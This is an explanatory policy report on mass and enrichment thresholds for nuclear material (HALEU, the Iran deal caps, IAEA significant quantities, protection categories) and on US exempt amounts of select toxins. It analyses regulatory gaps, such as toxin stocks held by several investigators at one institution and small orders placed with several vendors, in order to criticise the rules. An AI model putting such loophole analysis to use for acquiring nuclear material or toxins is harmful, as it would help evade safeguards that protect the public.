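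Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the boundary is in the wrong place. They estimated from public data that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, and that a bomb containing between several hundred kilograms and about a ton of 19.75 percent uranium could match or exceed the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Many of the new reactor designs call for hundreds or thousands of kilograms, so one reactor might contain enough for a bomb. They also cited J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos until 1973 and told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was usable in weapons.

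The article gives several possible reasons why American security rules nevertheless treated uranium enriched below 20 percent lightly. Research reactors held little of it, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once. An industry panel that shaped the rules in the 1960s also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, and HALEU seemed a minor risk by comparison. Details of the official studies remain classified. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian reactors, adopted 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its rule on physical protection.

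Kemp and colleagues asked Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with an independent review. In the meantime, they thought the public evidence supported limiting power reactor fuel to enrichments below 10 to 12 percent. They also thought that if companies kept using more enriched fuel, dangerous quantities of it should get Category I protection, the strictest American level, which requires guards to prevent a theft. HALEU currently gets at most Category II protection, which aims to detect a theft early.

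The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, rejected most of this in an open letter. It pointed out that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and credited IAEA inspections and national export controls for that record. It said that making an explosive from HALEU would be very complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. It also objected to the United States changing the boundary alone, because the international community had set the existing one through the IAEA after careful study.

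The record of safe use comes mainly from reactors that held small amounts, while Kemp and colleagues are worried about large amounts. The letter's history is also doubtful, because Hafstad wrote his memorandum three years before the IAEA existed, and his 20 percent figure was an American decision about American exports. The society is more convincing when it says that a public formula with approximate inputs cannot settle how hard such a weapon would be to build. The people who know the answer have security clearances and cannot publish it. The society's point about acting alone also matters in practice, because a lower American limit would do little if other suppliers sold 19.75 percent fuel to the same customers.

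Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, wrote a noncommittal official reply to *Science* in January 2025. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) said the risk depends on the reactor type and on the quantity and form of the fuel as well as its enrichment. She added that her agency had regularly evaluated HALEU and was finalizing plans to commission a report from the National Academies. That report does not appear to have come out yet.

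Meanwhile, the Department of Energy has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU capacity, according to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The NNSA also dilutes surplus HEU into HALEU for industry, according to its *DNN Sentinel* (2026). Dilution brings the uranium below 20 percent, where the law treats it as less dangerous, but if Kemp and colleagues are right, a large stock of it is still not harmless.

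The NRC has since moved partway toward the critics' position. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed that June, the NRC acknowledged that its security requirements for Category II material date from 1979. After September 11, 2001, it ordered extra security at fuel plants in Categories I and III, but no fuel plant then had a license for Category II quantities, and it never developed equivalent measures for them. The proposed rule would require "prompt" rather than "early" detection of a theft, along with measures to delay anyone trying to remove material in bulk. Existing license holders could keep their current programs, which the NRC says already meet the new objectives.

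This would strengthen the duty attached to Category II without moving the 20 percent boundary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemned most of the NRC's package but called the HALEU provision a "bright spot". Edwin Lyman, who works there and co-wrote the *Science* article, addresses the missing number, the amount of HALEU that should trigger the strictest protection, in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025). Such a quantity would bring back a mass limit much like Hafstad's, but it would determine how many guards a site needs instead of how much fuel a country may import.

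### A negotiated cap: Iran in 2015

The 20 percent boundary applies to everyone, while a negotiated cap is a lower limit that one state accepts in return for concessions. The best-known example is the deal Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In exchange for sanctions relief, Iran agreed that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

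Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent is ordinary power reactor fuel and cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with an estimated two to three months before the deal. That time depends on how much enrichment work Iran has already put into its stockpile and how fast its centrifuges can do the rest. A cap on the enrichment level alone would not have controlled either, so the deal also limited the size of the stockpile and the number of working centrifuges.

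The table above shows why the stock limit was essential. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes almost two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, so a larger stock means more of that work is already done. The 300-kilogram limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas, and that amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. Since it takes about 27 kilograms at 3.67 percent to make one kilogram at 90 percent, the permitted stock would have yielded less than 8 kilograms, a little over a quarter of the IAEA's reference amount. Before the deal, Iran had about ten tons of low-enriched material, more than thirty times the limit. If the deal had capped only the percentage, Iran could have kept a stock of that size and added to it every year.

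A cap like this also depends on inspection. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapon-grade uranium, and a cylinder of gas looks the same from the outside at either enrichment, so inspectors have to take samples, weigh cylinders, and install seals and cameras. They also have to be reasonably sure that Iran has no undeclared plant, because even perfect measurements at a declared site would miss uranium enriched elsewhere. The 2015 deal therefore let the IAEA monitor earlier steps as well, including the production of centrifuge parts and uranium ore concentrate.

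### How Iran passed the limits

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran waited a year and then openly exceeded the limits. In July 2019 its stock of enriched uranium passed 300 kilograms, and about a week later it enriched above 3.67 percent. It reached 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April.

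Because inspectors were present, other governments learned of each step promptly. The thresholds gave them warning but could not restrain Iran once the deal had failed. That warning then became less reliable. Iran cut back the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of Iran's production and inventory of centrifuges and could not restore this knowledge. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) describes restrictions on access gradually tightening from 2018 onward.

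Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in during the 12-day war that followed. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but stressed that this did not mean Iran had one. By the calculation above, uranium enriched to 60 percent has already had about 98 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

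### The position in late 2026

Inspectors have not seen that stock since, though the IAEA's guidelines call for checking highly enriched material every month. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, but that Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites that year. In November 2026, however, Grossi reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

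Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) also reports that Iran worries information given to the IAEA might leak. The worry is understandable after two wars, but secrecy gives other governments more reason to assume the worst. The IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where it believes Iran stores uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 attack. The agency had planned to visit on the day the bombing began, and it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

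Talks on a new limit have stalled. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and a ceasefire followed on April 8. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on June 18 that gave them until August 17 to reach agreement on Iran's nuclear program and sanctions, but they did not make enough progress. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that in mid-November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice President Vance, who had been involved in the negotiations, to domestic issues. In early December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that "the path of diplomacy is not closed" but that Washington would first have to meet seven demands or take steps to build trust.

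The two governments disagree about both Iran's existing enriched uranium and future enrichment. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to a source cited in webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Araghchi is willing to negotiate over the 60 percent material but not to send it abroad. The June memorandum contained a possible compromise. Its draft text required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, according to American officials cited in Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

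Dilution would have to be combined with a new stock limit. If Iran mixed all 440.9 kilograms with natural uranium to bring the enrichment down to 3.67 percent, it would comply with the old enrichment cap but have nearly nine tons of uranium, more than 40 times what the 2015 deal allowed, and that uranium would retain most of the original enrichment work. Iran would have to export most of the diluted material, turn it into reactor fuel or dilute it all the way back to natural levels. Inspectors would first have to find and measure the stock. An IAEA report quoted in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* warned that the agency could not give the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

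## Significant quantities and graded protection of nuclear material

The IAEA's reference amount for one uranium bomb is one of several figures it calls significant quantities. Inspectors use these figures to plan how closely to watch a country's nuclear material, in case its government secretly takes some for weapons. Governments also have to protect the material from thieves, and for that they use a separate, much lower set of masses.

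### What a significant quantity is

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making an explosive device "cannot be excluded". For what the IAEA calls direct-use materials, the amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 8 kilograms of uranium-233 (a fissile isotope that reactors can make from thorium) or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). For low-enriched uranium (LEU) it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and for natural uranium it is 10 tonnes of total uranium.

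Each significant quantity allows for the material a bomb maker would unavoidably lose in processing and machining. It differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

Because the IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in enriched uranium, a significant quantity weighs about 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20 percent. Just below 20 percent, the LEU figure applies and the weight rises to about 380 kilograms. A government with centrifuges could enrich that much uranium further and make more than one bomb. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calculated that 375 kilograms of 20 percent uranium would yield 79 to 80 kilograms at 93.5 percent, or about three significant quantities of HEU. The higher LEU figure makes sense only if inspectors can expect to notice the further enrichment.

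The legal duty to detect diverted nuclear material came before the numbers used to apply it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection. The model inspection agreement commits the IAEA to "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but its drafters defined neither term. An advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers for both in 1977. According to Cochran, the group presented them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The amounts for direct-use material come from a 1967 United Nations document and refer to what a country would need for its first bomb, rather than the minimum an experienced nuclear power could use.

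The significant quantity is a target for inspectors, who try to check each plant thoroughly enough to conclude that nobody has removed that much during the accounting period, usually a year. None of these figures is an allowance. A country with a standard safeguards agreement puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under inspection, and secretly removing one kilogram of declared plutonium breaks the agreement just as removing eight does.

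They also have to notice in time. The IAEA estimates how long a government would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal bomb parts, assuming that it already has the workshops, has practiced with substitute materials and has tested the rest of the bomb. The detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary roughly follow these conversion times:

| Material taken | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
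|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated plutonium or HEU compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| LEU, natural uranium or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA can accept longer detection times in countries where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought the estimate for metal was realistic. He estimated that Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb within nine days of receiving the metal. He was puzzled that the IAEA's detection goal is nevertheless a month. Inspectors could meet that goal and still arrive about three weeks after the parts were ready. Cochran added that tight budgets and resistance from member countries kept inspections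 less frequent than the goals required. Heinonen (2017), who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, writes that the agency gives its quantity goal more weight than its timeliness goal when it evaluates its own work.

### What accounting can detect

One of Cochran's examples is a small plant that recovers plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year. The fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so the plant handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium a year.

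At the end of the year, accountants at a plant that processes 800 kilograms of plutonium annually add the plutonium that came in to the opening stock, then subtract what went out and what is still there. The IAEA calls the remainder material unaccounted for. With perfect measurements, it would be zero unless some plutonium had gone missing. But much of the plutonium is dissolved in tanks or stuck inside equipment, where it is hard to measure. If the uncertainty is 1 percent of the year's throughput, it amounts to 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. An error of that size could hide the theft of 8 kilograms, or could make that much plutonium appear to be missing when none had been taken.

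Suppose the 1 percent is a standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed. If the inspectors want at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they can raise the alarm only when more than 1.645 × 8, or about 13 kilograms, is unaccounted for. A real loss of 8 kilograms would then set off the alarm only about one time in four. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to be 2 × 1.645 × 8, or about 26 kilograms, which is more than three significant quantities.

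More frequent stocktaking helps against a sudden theft. In a month the plant handles about 67 kilograms, so the uncertainty is only about 0.7 kilograms and a loss of 8 kilograms would be obvious. Frequent stocktaking helps less against what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, in which a government takes a little at a time. If the same instrument reads slightly wrong every month, the errors add up instead of canceling out, and the small thefts they hide can add up too.

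The IAEA therefore treats accounting as its fundamental method but supplements it with containment and surveillance. Inspectors seal containers to detect whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record whether anyone has moved them. Neither method depends on weighing the plutonium, so a larger throughput does not make them less sensitive. That matters because some commercial plants are ten times the size of the one in the example. Cochran thought a government with such a plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it.

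### The argument for much lower figures

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the direct-use amounts were about eight times too high and should be lowered to 1 kilogram for plutonium and uranium-233, and 3 kilograms for the uranium-235 in HEU. They had first asked the IAEA for this change in August 1994, when German authorities were seizing plutonium and uranium believed to have been smuggled from Russia.

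Cochran and Paine relied mainly on historical evidence. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with a force of 20 kilotons. They estimated that the same design with about half as much plutonium would still have produced one kiloton, enough to devastate the center of a city. The US government already let its weapons experts acknowledge that 4 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. The IAEA had dismissed smaller amounts as a special case that required "highly sophisticated techniques" available to the nuclear powers. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers had mastered those techniques by the early 1950s, that much of the knowledge had since become public, and that the IAEA's inspectors worked in technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany.

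They also objected to how the IAEA had used the estimates. A government could take material from several plants, so they thought the threshold for each should be well below the amount needed for a bomb. The allowance for manufacturing losses raised the threshold instead, even though a bomb maker could recover much of the lost material.

Bruno Pellaud, the IAEA's head of safeguards, mostly avoided the physics in the agency's formal reply. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the figures repeatedly and had never found enough reason to change them after considering the mass needed, the isotopes, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, and that this chance does not suddenly disappear below 8 kilograms. David Kyd, the agency's spokesman, told the Wall Street Journal more bluntly that the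 IAEA had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that its member states set them. He thought lower figures could easily double the $68 million the agency spent each year on inspections.

Other experts disagreed about the remedy. The physicist Richard Garwin wanted the plutonium figure cut to 4 kilograms or somewhat less. J. Carson Mark, whose testimony about 10 percent uranium was later cited by critics of HALEU, accepted that skilled designers could build a bomb with less than the official amounts but doubted that terrorists could. He called it a "self-deluding mistake" to announce a lower standard. An executive at an American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, which separated plutonium commercially, accused NRDC of trying to shut down her industry.

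A second example from Cochran and Paine shows why the industry was worried. A fuel factory handles 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, and 15 kilograms of it gets stuck in the equipment, where the operators can measure it only to within 10 percent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. The IAEA would not become seriously concerned for about five years if the significant quantity were 8 kilograms, but if it were 1 kilogram, the agency would have to ask the operators to stop and clean out the equipment within the first year.

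The IAEA's own spokesman conceded Cochran and Paine's technical argument, but it is less clear whether the agency should have adopted their numbers. If accounting at a plant cannot rule out a loss of 8 kilograms, it cannot rule out a loss of 1 kilogram either, so the agency would have had to demand frequent shutdowns or admit every year that it had missed its goal. Most member states could not accept that outcome, but NRDC could because it did not want weapon-usable material in commerce anyway.

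Leaving the figures unchanged does harm because people mistake them for the amount needed for a bomb. In 1994 the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. Cochran and Paine thought the same amount might be enough for five or more. Three decades later, Moore (2025) was still correcting this mistake in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same it would need to inspect about twice as often, which makes any change politically difficult for an underfunded agency. The significant quantity began as a harm-based threshold, but the inspection budget is now a major reason it hasn't changed.

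The IAEA has changed how it uses the figures. Under criteria developed between 1988 and 1995, inspectors assumed that any country might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb. They now estimate how long each country would need to obtain one significant quantity by each plausible route, and they concentrate on routes that are short or involve sensitive material. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries by mid-2025. For almost all of them, the expected number of inspections and other field visits stayed the same or fell.

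### Categories for protection against theft

The IAEA publishes its recommendations on guarding nuclear material as INFCIRC/225. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, uses the same masses as INFCIRC/225 for plutonium and for HEU. Both sort material into Categories I, II and III, as the American rules do. Under the convention, a site that stores Category III material during an international shipment must control access to the storage area. Category II material also requires a physical barrier and constant surveillance. For Category I, the site must also admit only people whose trustworthiness the authorities have checked, and its guards must be in close contact with a response force.

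The NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reprints the masses from the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225. For material that has not been in a reactor, they are:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | none | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
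| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

Category I begins at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for HEU. Lower figures are sensible because a gang could combine material from several thefts. They are probably also easier for governments to accept. A site with plutonium needs guards anyway, and its operator or government pays for them, whereas lowering the significant quantity would create more work for an international agency with a fixed budget.

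Someone who holds both uranium and plutonium could have too little of each for Category I but enough for a bomb in total. The American rules deal with this through an aggregation rule. The NRC uses the term "formula quantity" for the amount that triggers its strictest protection, which is 5,000 grams or more by the formula

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium),

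where the uranium-235 is in HEU. A site with 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 1 kilogram of plutonium scores 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500 grams and gets the strictest protection, although each material would be in Category II by itself.

### Dilution and attractiveness

The international table accounts for enrichment and, to some extent, radiation. Fuel that was in Category I or II before it went into a reactor may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one meter, a level at which an hour's exposure could make a thief ill.

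But the table takes no account of dilution or chemical form. Two kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a coat pocket, but if the same amount were spread through two tonnes of factory scrap, a thief would need a truck to steal it and a chemical plant to recover it. By mass alone both are in Category I, so an operator might spend as much on guarding the scrap as the metal. The significant quantity and the protection categories also treat all mixtures of plutonium isotopes alike, except those that are mostly plutonium-238. *The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards*, an Australian government paper, distinguishes several grades of plutonium, including one from recycled fuel that contains about 30 percent or more plutonium-240.

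The US Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons plants, responded to the problem of form by adding a second metric. It grades material from A to E by its attractiveness to a bomb maker and applies different mass thresholds at different levels. In the version Cochran and Paine described in 1995, complete weapons (level A) got Category I protection in any quantity. Weapon parts and pure metal (level B) entered Category I at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235, the same masses as in the international table. High-grade compounds and solutions (level C) entered it only at 6 kilograms of plutonium or 20 kilograms of uranium-235. Three kilograms of plutonium oxide would therefore be in Category I under INFCIRC/225 but not under the department's rules.

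That is a large reduction in protection for a modest obstacle, at least if the thief is well prepared. The IAEA estimates that a government with its workshops ready would need one to three weeks to make bomb parts from plutonium oxide, compared with 7 to 10 days from metal. The reduction is easier to justify when the thief is a criminal gang with no chemical plant, which might never manage the conversion, or when the material is so dilute that the thief would have to carry away far more weight.

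### The small quantities protocol

Most countries have no nuclear industry to inspect. In 1974 the IAEA introduced a standard small quantities protocol for states that had little or no nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. The protocol suspended most of the safeguards agreement, including routine inspections, as long as the state stayed below certain limits.

Plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium share a combined limit of one kilogram, weighted for enrichment. Plutonium counts at its full weight, HEU at its weight times its enrichment, and LEU at its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. For uranium enriched to 5 percent, the multiplier is 5 × 0.05², or 0.0125, so a state could hold 80 kilograms of it. The two uranium formulas give the same result at 20 percent, which avoids the sudden jump found in the significant quantities. Natural uranium has a much looser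 limit of 10 tonnes, a full significant quantity.

The original protocol also suspended the state's duty to give the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that the IAEA therefore could not verify that a state qualified. It granted the protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility. A state that exceeded the limits was supposed to notify the agency, but inspectors had no routine way to find out if it did not.

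In September 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and tightened it. The IAEA (2005) reported that 76 states had one in force by then. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) contains the new version. The board kept the quantity limits but restored the initial report and the right to inspect. It also made the protocol unavailable to any state that had a nuclear facility or had decided to build one. Under the old text, a state could build an entire reactor and keep its protocol until nuclear material was about to go in.

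Each protocol is an agreement between the IAEA and one state, so the board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Instead, it authorized the agency to negotiate the change with each of them. Twenty years later, at the end of June 2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original. Saudi Arabia, which had been building its first research reactor, had given up its original protocol within the previous year.

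The IAEA now says it can no longer draw any conclusion about whether the remaining states' nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2024 it reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in June that the problem persisted and urged the remaining states to update or give up their protocols.

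## Exempt amounts of dangerous toxins

A toxin is a poison made by a living thing, such as a plant, a snail or a bacterium. The United States regulates nine toxins or families of toxins under its select agent rules, which also cover viruses and bacteria such as those that cause smallpox and plague. Researchers who keep only a small amount of a toxin are exempt from most of these rules. The limits are set by weight, like the categories of nuclear material, but are measured in milligrams.

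A 2002 law on bioterrorism requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, and to review the list at least every two years. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, and the Department of Agriculture run the system together as the Federal Select Agent Program. Anyone who holds a listed agent or toxin must register unless an exemption applies.

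Registration is burdensome. The January 2017 final rule (HHS, 2017) requires registered organizations to maintain physical security, obtain government approval for each person with access, provide training, keep complete records, and hold an annual drill to test their safety and security plans. Holding a regulated item without registering can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

### Who may hold an exempt amount

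eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, the online text of the current rule, limits the exemption to principal investigators (the scientists whom institutions designate to direct projects), doctors and vets who are treating patients, and companies that make or distribute the toxin.

HHS's exemption at first named only principal investigators. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) added doctors who treat patients with a toxin and the companies that supply them, explaining that HHS had never meant to regulate either group. A commenter had also asked whether the "aggregate amount" of a toxin meant the full weight of an impure preparation or only the toxin in it, the same question that arose with the diluted tarvene. In the same rule, HHS deleted the confusing phrase about pure and impure forms and said the limits applied to the total amount of toxin regardless of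 its form.

HHS raised nearly all the limits in 2017. The earlier limits below come from *Maximum Toxin Amounts Excluded from Regulation*, a CDC table archived in 2008.

| Toxin | Before the 2017 rule | After the 2017 rule | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum neurotoxins | 0.5 mg | 1 mg | 1 mg |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxins | 5 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| Ricin | 100 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
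| Saxitoxin | 100 mg | 500 mg | 500 mg |
| T-2 toxin | 1,000 mg | 10,000 mg | 10,000 mg |
| Conotoxins | 100 mg | 100 mg | 200 mg |

Each limit applies separately to one toxin or family of toxins. The rule has no formula for adding different toxins together, whereas the NRC has one for uranium and plutonium. Sending any amount of a listed toxin abroad still requires an export license. An organization that has registered a toxin must follow the full rules for any amount of it.

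### From casualties to milligrams

The original limits came from expert judgment. HHS explained in 2005 that the limits reflected each toxin's potency and how much someone could hold without endangering the public or raising concerns about a weapon with widespread effects. It did not give a number of casualties. Eight of the twelve entries in the old table had the same limit, 100 milligrams, which suggests that the experts sorted toxins into broad bands instead of calculating a limit for each.

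HHS based the 2017 limits on Department of Homeland Security models, which estimated how many people various amounts of each toxin could expose to a median lethal dose or a median toxic dose. A median lethal dose kills half of those who receive it, and a median toxic dose makes half of them ill. HHS chose amounts that would expose fewer than ten people by inhalation or fewer than a hundred by ingestion. The limits therefore tolerate some harm, because if ten people each received exactly a median lethal dose, about five would be expected to die.

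Pillai, West and colleagues explain in *The development and use of decision support framework* (2022) that experts chose ten and a hundred as the numbers of casualties that would amount to a significant public health threat or require a significant response. The models were deliberately close to the worst case, so a real attempt would probably expose fewer people. But the count leaves out everyone who would receive less than the median dose, probably a much larger group, and people who would only believe they had been exposed, who could be even more numerous.

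The method requires a published median dose for the toxin. For some toxins of interest, nobody had measured a median dose for inhalation or ingestion, which Pillai and colleagues call a key limitation.

The IAEA derived its significant quantities partly from physics, because a nuclear explosive needs a minimum amount of material. Toxins have no comparable minimum, since a very small amount can harm one person and a larger amount can harm more. HHS had to decide how many casualties were too many, which it could not determine from toxicology. A government with a lower tolerance for casualties could use the same models and set lower limits.

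HHS also argued in 2005 that regulating very small quantities would unreasonably burden the public, and that the law required it to keep toxins available for research and teaching. Even so, the limits are based mainly on harm, because officials raised them after a new estimate of the harm, not because a new supplier had appeared.

HHS inadvertently left conotoxins, which come from cone snail venom, out of the 2017 increases, as CDC acknowledged in a proposed rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). Their lethal doses were comparable to those of toxins with much higher limits, so CDC used the same models to propose a limit of 200 milligrams. CDC's final rule of December 2024 took effect on January 16, 2025, almost eight years after the other increases. The mistake had kept the limit too strict, which probably explains the lack of urgency, but the delay shows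 that a review every two years does not guarantee a correction. The limits had not changed again by mid-August 2026.

### Objections to the higher limits

Ten comments on the 2017 rule supported the increases and five opposed them. HHS adopted them as proposed.

One critic argued that whether an attack counts as a high-consequence event depends on public and media attention as well as the number of people affected. HHS replied that media impact was not an appropriate consideration. It dismissed the point too quickly, because the experts had based their casualty figures partly on the public health response an attack would require, and frightened people who come to hospitals increase the response needed even if they were not exposed.

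The same critic wanted HHS to consider how much toxin researchers actually need. HHS refused. It considered need subjective because a small academic laboratory and a developer of detection tests require different amounts. Pillai and colleagues had also explored this alternative by asking experts how much toxin would be reasonable for one investigator's research or teaching.

An advantage of HHS's position is that every investigator has the same limit and no official decides whose research deserves more. But a casualty calculation gives only the largest amount the public can tolerate in an unregistered laboratory, which may be far more than the laboratory will use. If most investigators need a tenth of the limit, a lower limit would hardly affect them and would leave less toxin outside the full security rules. HHS could have asked experts how much a laboratory typically needs, then set the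 limit at that amount or the casualty figure, whichever was lower. The few laboratories that needed more would then have had to register.

Two commenters objected to the tenfold increase for ricin because they worried about laboratory accidents and criminal use. HHS considered a lethal accident unlikely and said the higher limit would make laboratory work more efficient. It conceded that someone with bad intentions could obtain more ricin, but did not think the new amount posed "a severe threat to public health and safety". That standard comes from the 2002 law, and an amount can fall well short of it and still be dangerous to individuals. The select agent rules leave protecting individuals largely to ordinary criminal law.

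### What counting per investigator leaves uncovered

The limit applies to each principal investigator's total stock of a toxin, so an investigator cannot avoid registration by dividing the stock among rooms or staff. If one investigator runs two laboratories, the stocks in both count toward the same limit, and giving some of the toxin to a supervised research assistant does not reduce the total.

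However, several investigators at one institution can each hold an exempt amount. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* confirms that the total "pertains to the PI [principal investigator] and not the entity". An institution with ten investigators could therefore have almost ten times the limit of a toxin without registering. The casualty calculation does not justify this, because HHS derived each limit from the harm that a single stock of that size could do. Ten such stocks in one building could together do more harm than HHS was willing to tolerate from one.

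Counting by institution would have problems too. A commenter on HHS's interim rule of December 2002, which the 2005 rule made final, objected to cumulative limits for a whole university whose laboratories might be hundreds of miles apart. Counting by investigator at least makes one identifiable person responsible for knowing what is in the freezer. Counting by building, much as the tarvene law counted by site, would probably fit the danger best, since someone could combine stocks far more easily within a building than across a state.

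Responsibility also lapses when the investigator leaves. CDC has received at least 100 reports of select agents or toxins found at organizations that had not registered them. Many of the reports involved samples from departed staff's studies that nobody had taken over. Some samples were labeled with obsolete names, and others had last been used decades before the rules existed.

In January 2024, CDC proposed an explicit duty to report such discoveries, but it put off its administrative proposals to a second rule. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) describes a September 2026 notice that invited comments until November 9 on a new form for these reports. Organizations would use the form whether or not they were registered with the program.

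### Recipient records below the limit

The limit applies to the amount an investigator has at any one time, not to the total over a year. A researcher can use up an exempt amount and order more, which is reasonable for ordinary work, but a dishonest buyer could exploit this. A commenter on the 2002 interim rule warned that a front laboratory could order slightly less than the limit for botulinum toxin from each of several vendors. In its 2005 reply, HHS defended the limit but did not address the use of several vendors.

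The program later required senders to exercise due diligence, to address stockpiling through repeated small orders. Anyone who transfers an exempt amount must record the recipient's name, institution and contact details, the toxin and the amount, and the recipient's stated legitimate need. HHS made the required records more specific in 2017, and CDC can inspect them without notice. The sender must also report suspicious activity. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the due diligence requirement applies to both registered and unregistered senders and involves no federal form.

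A laboratory with less than the threshold amount of a toxin is exempt from registration, but there should still be a record of who supplied the toxin and why.

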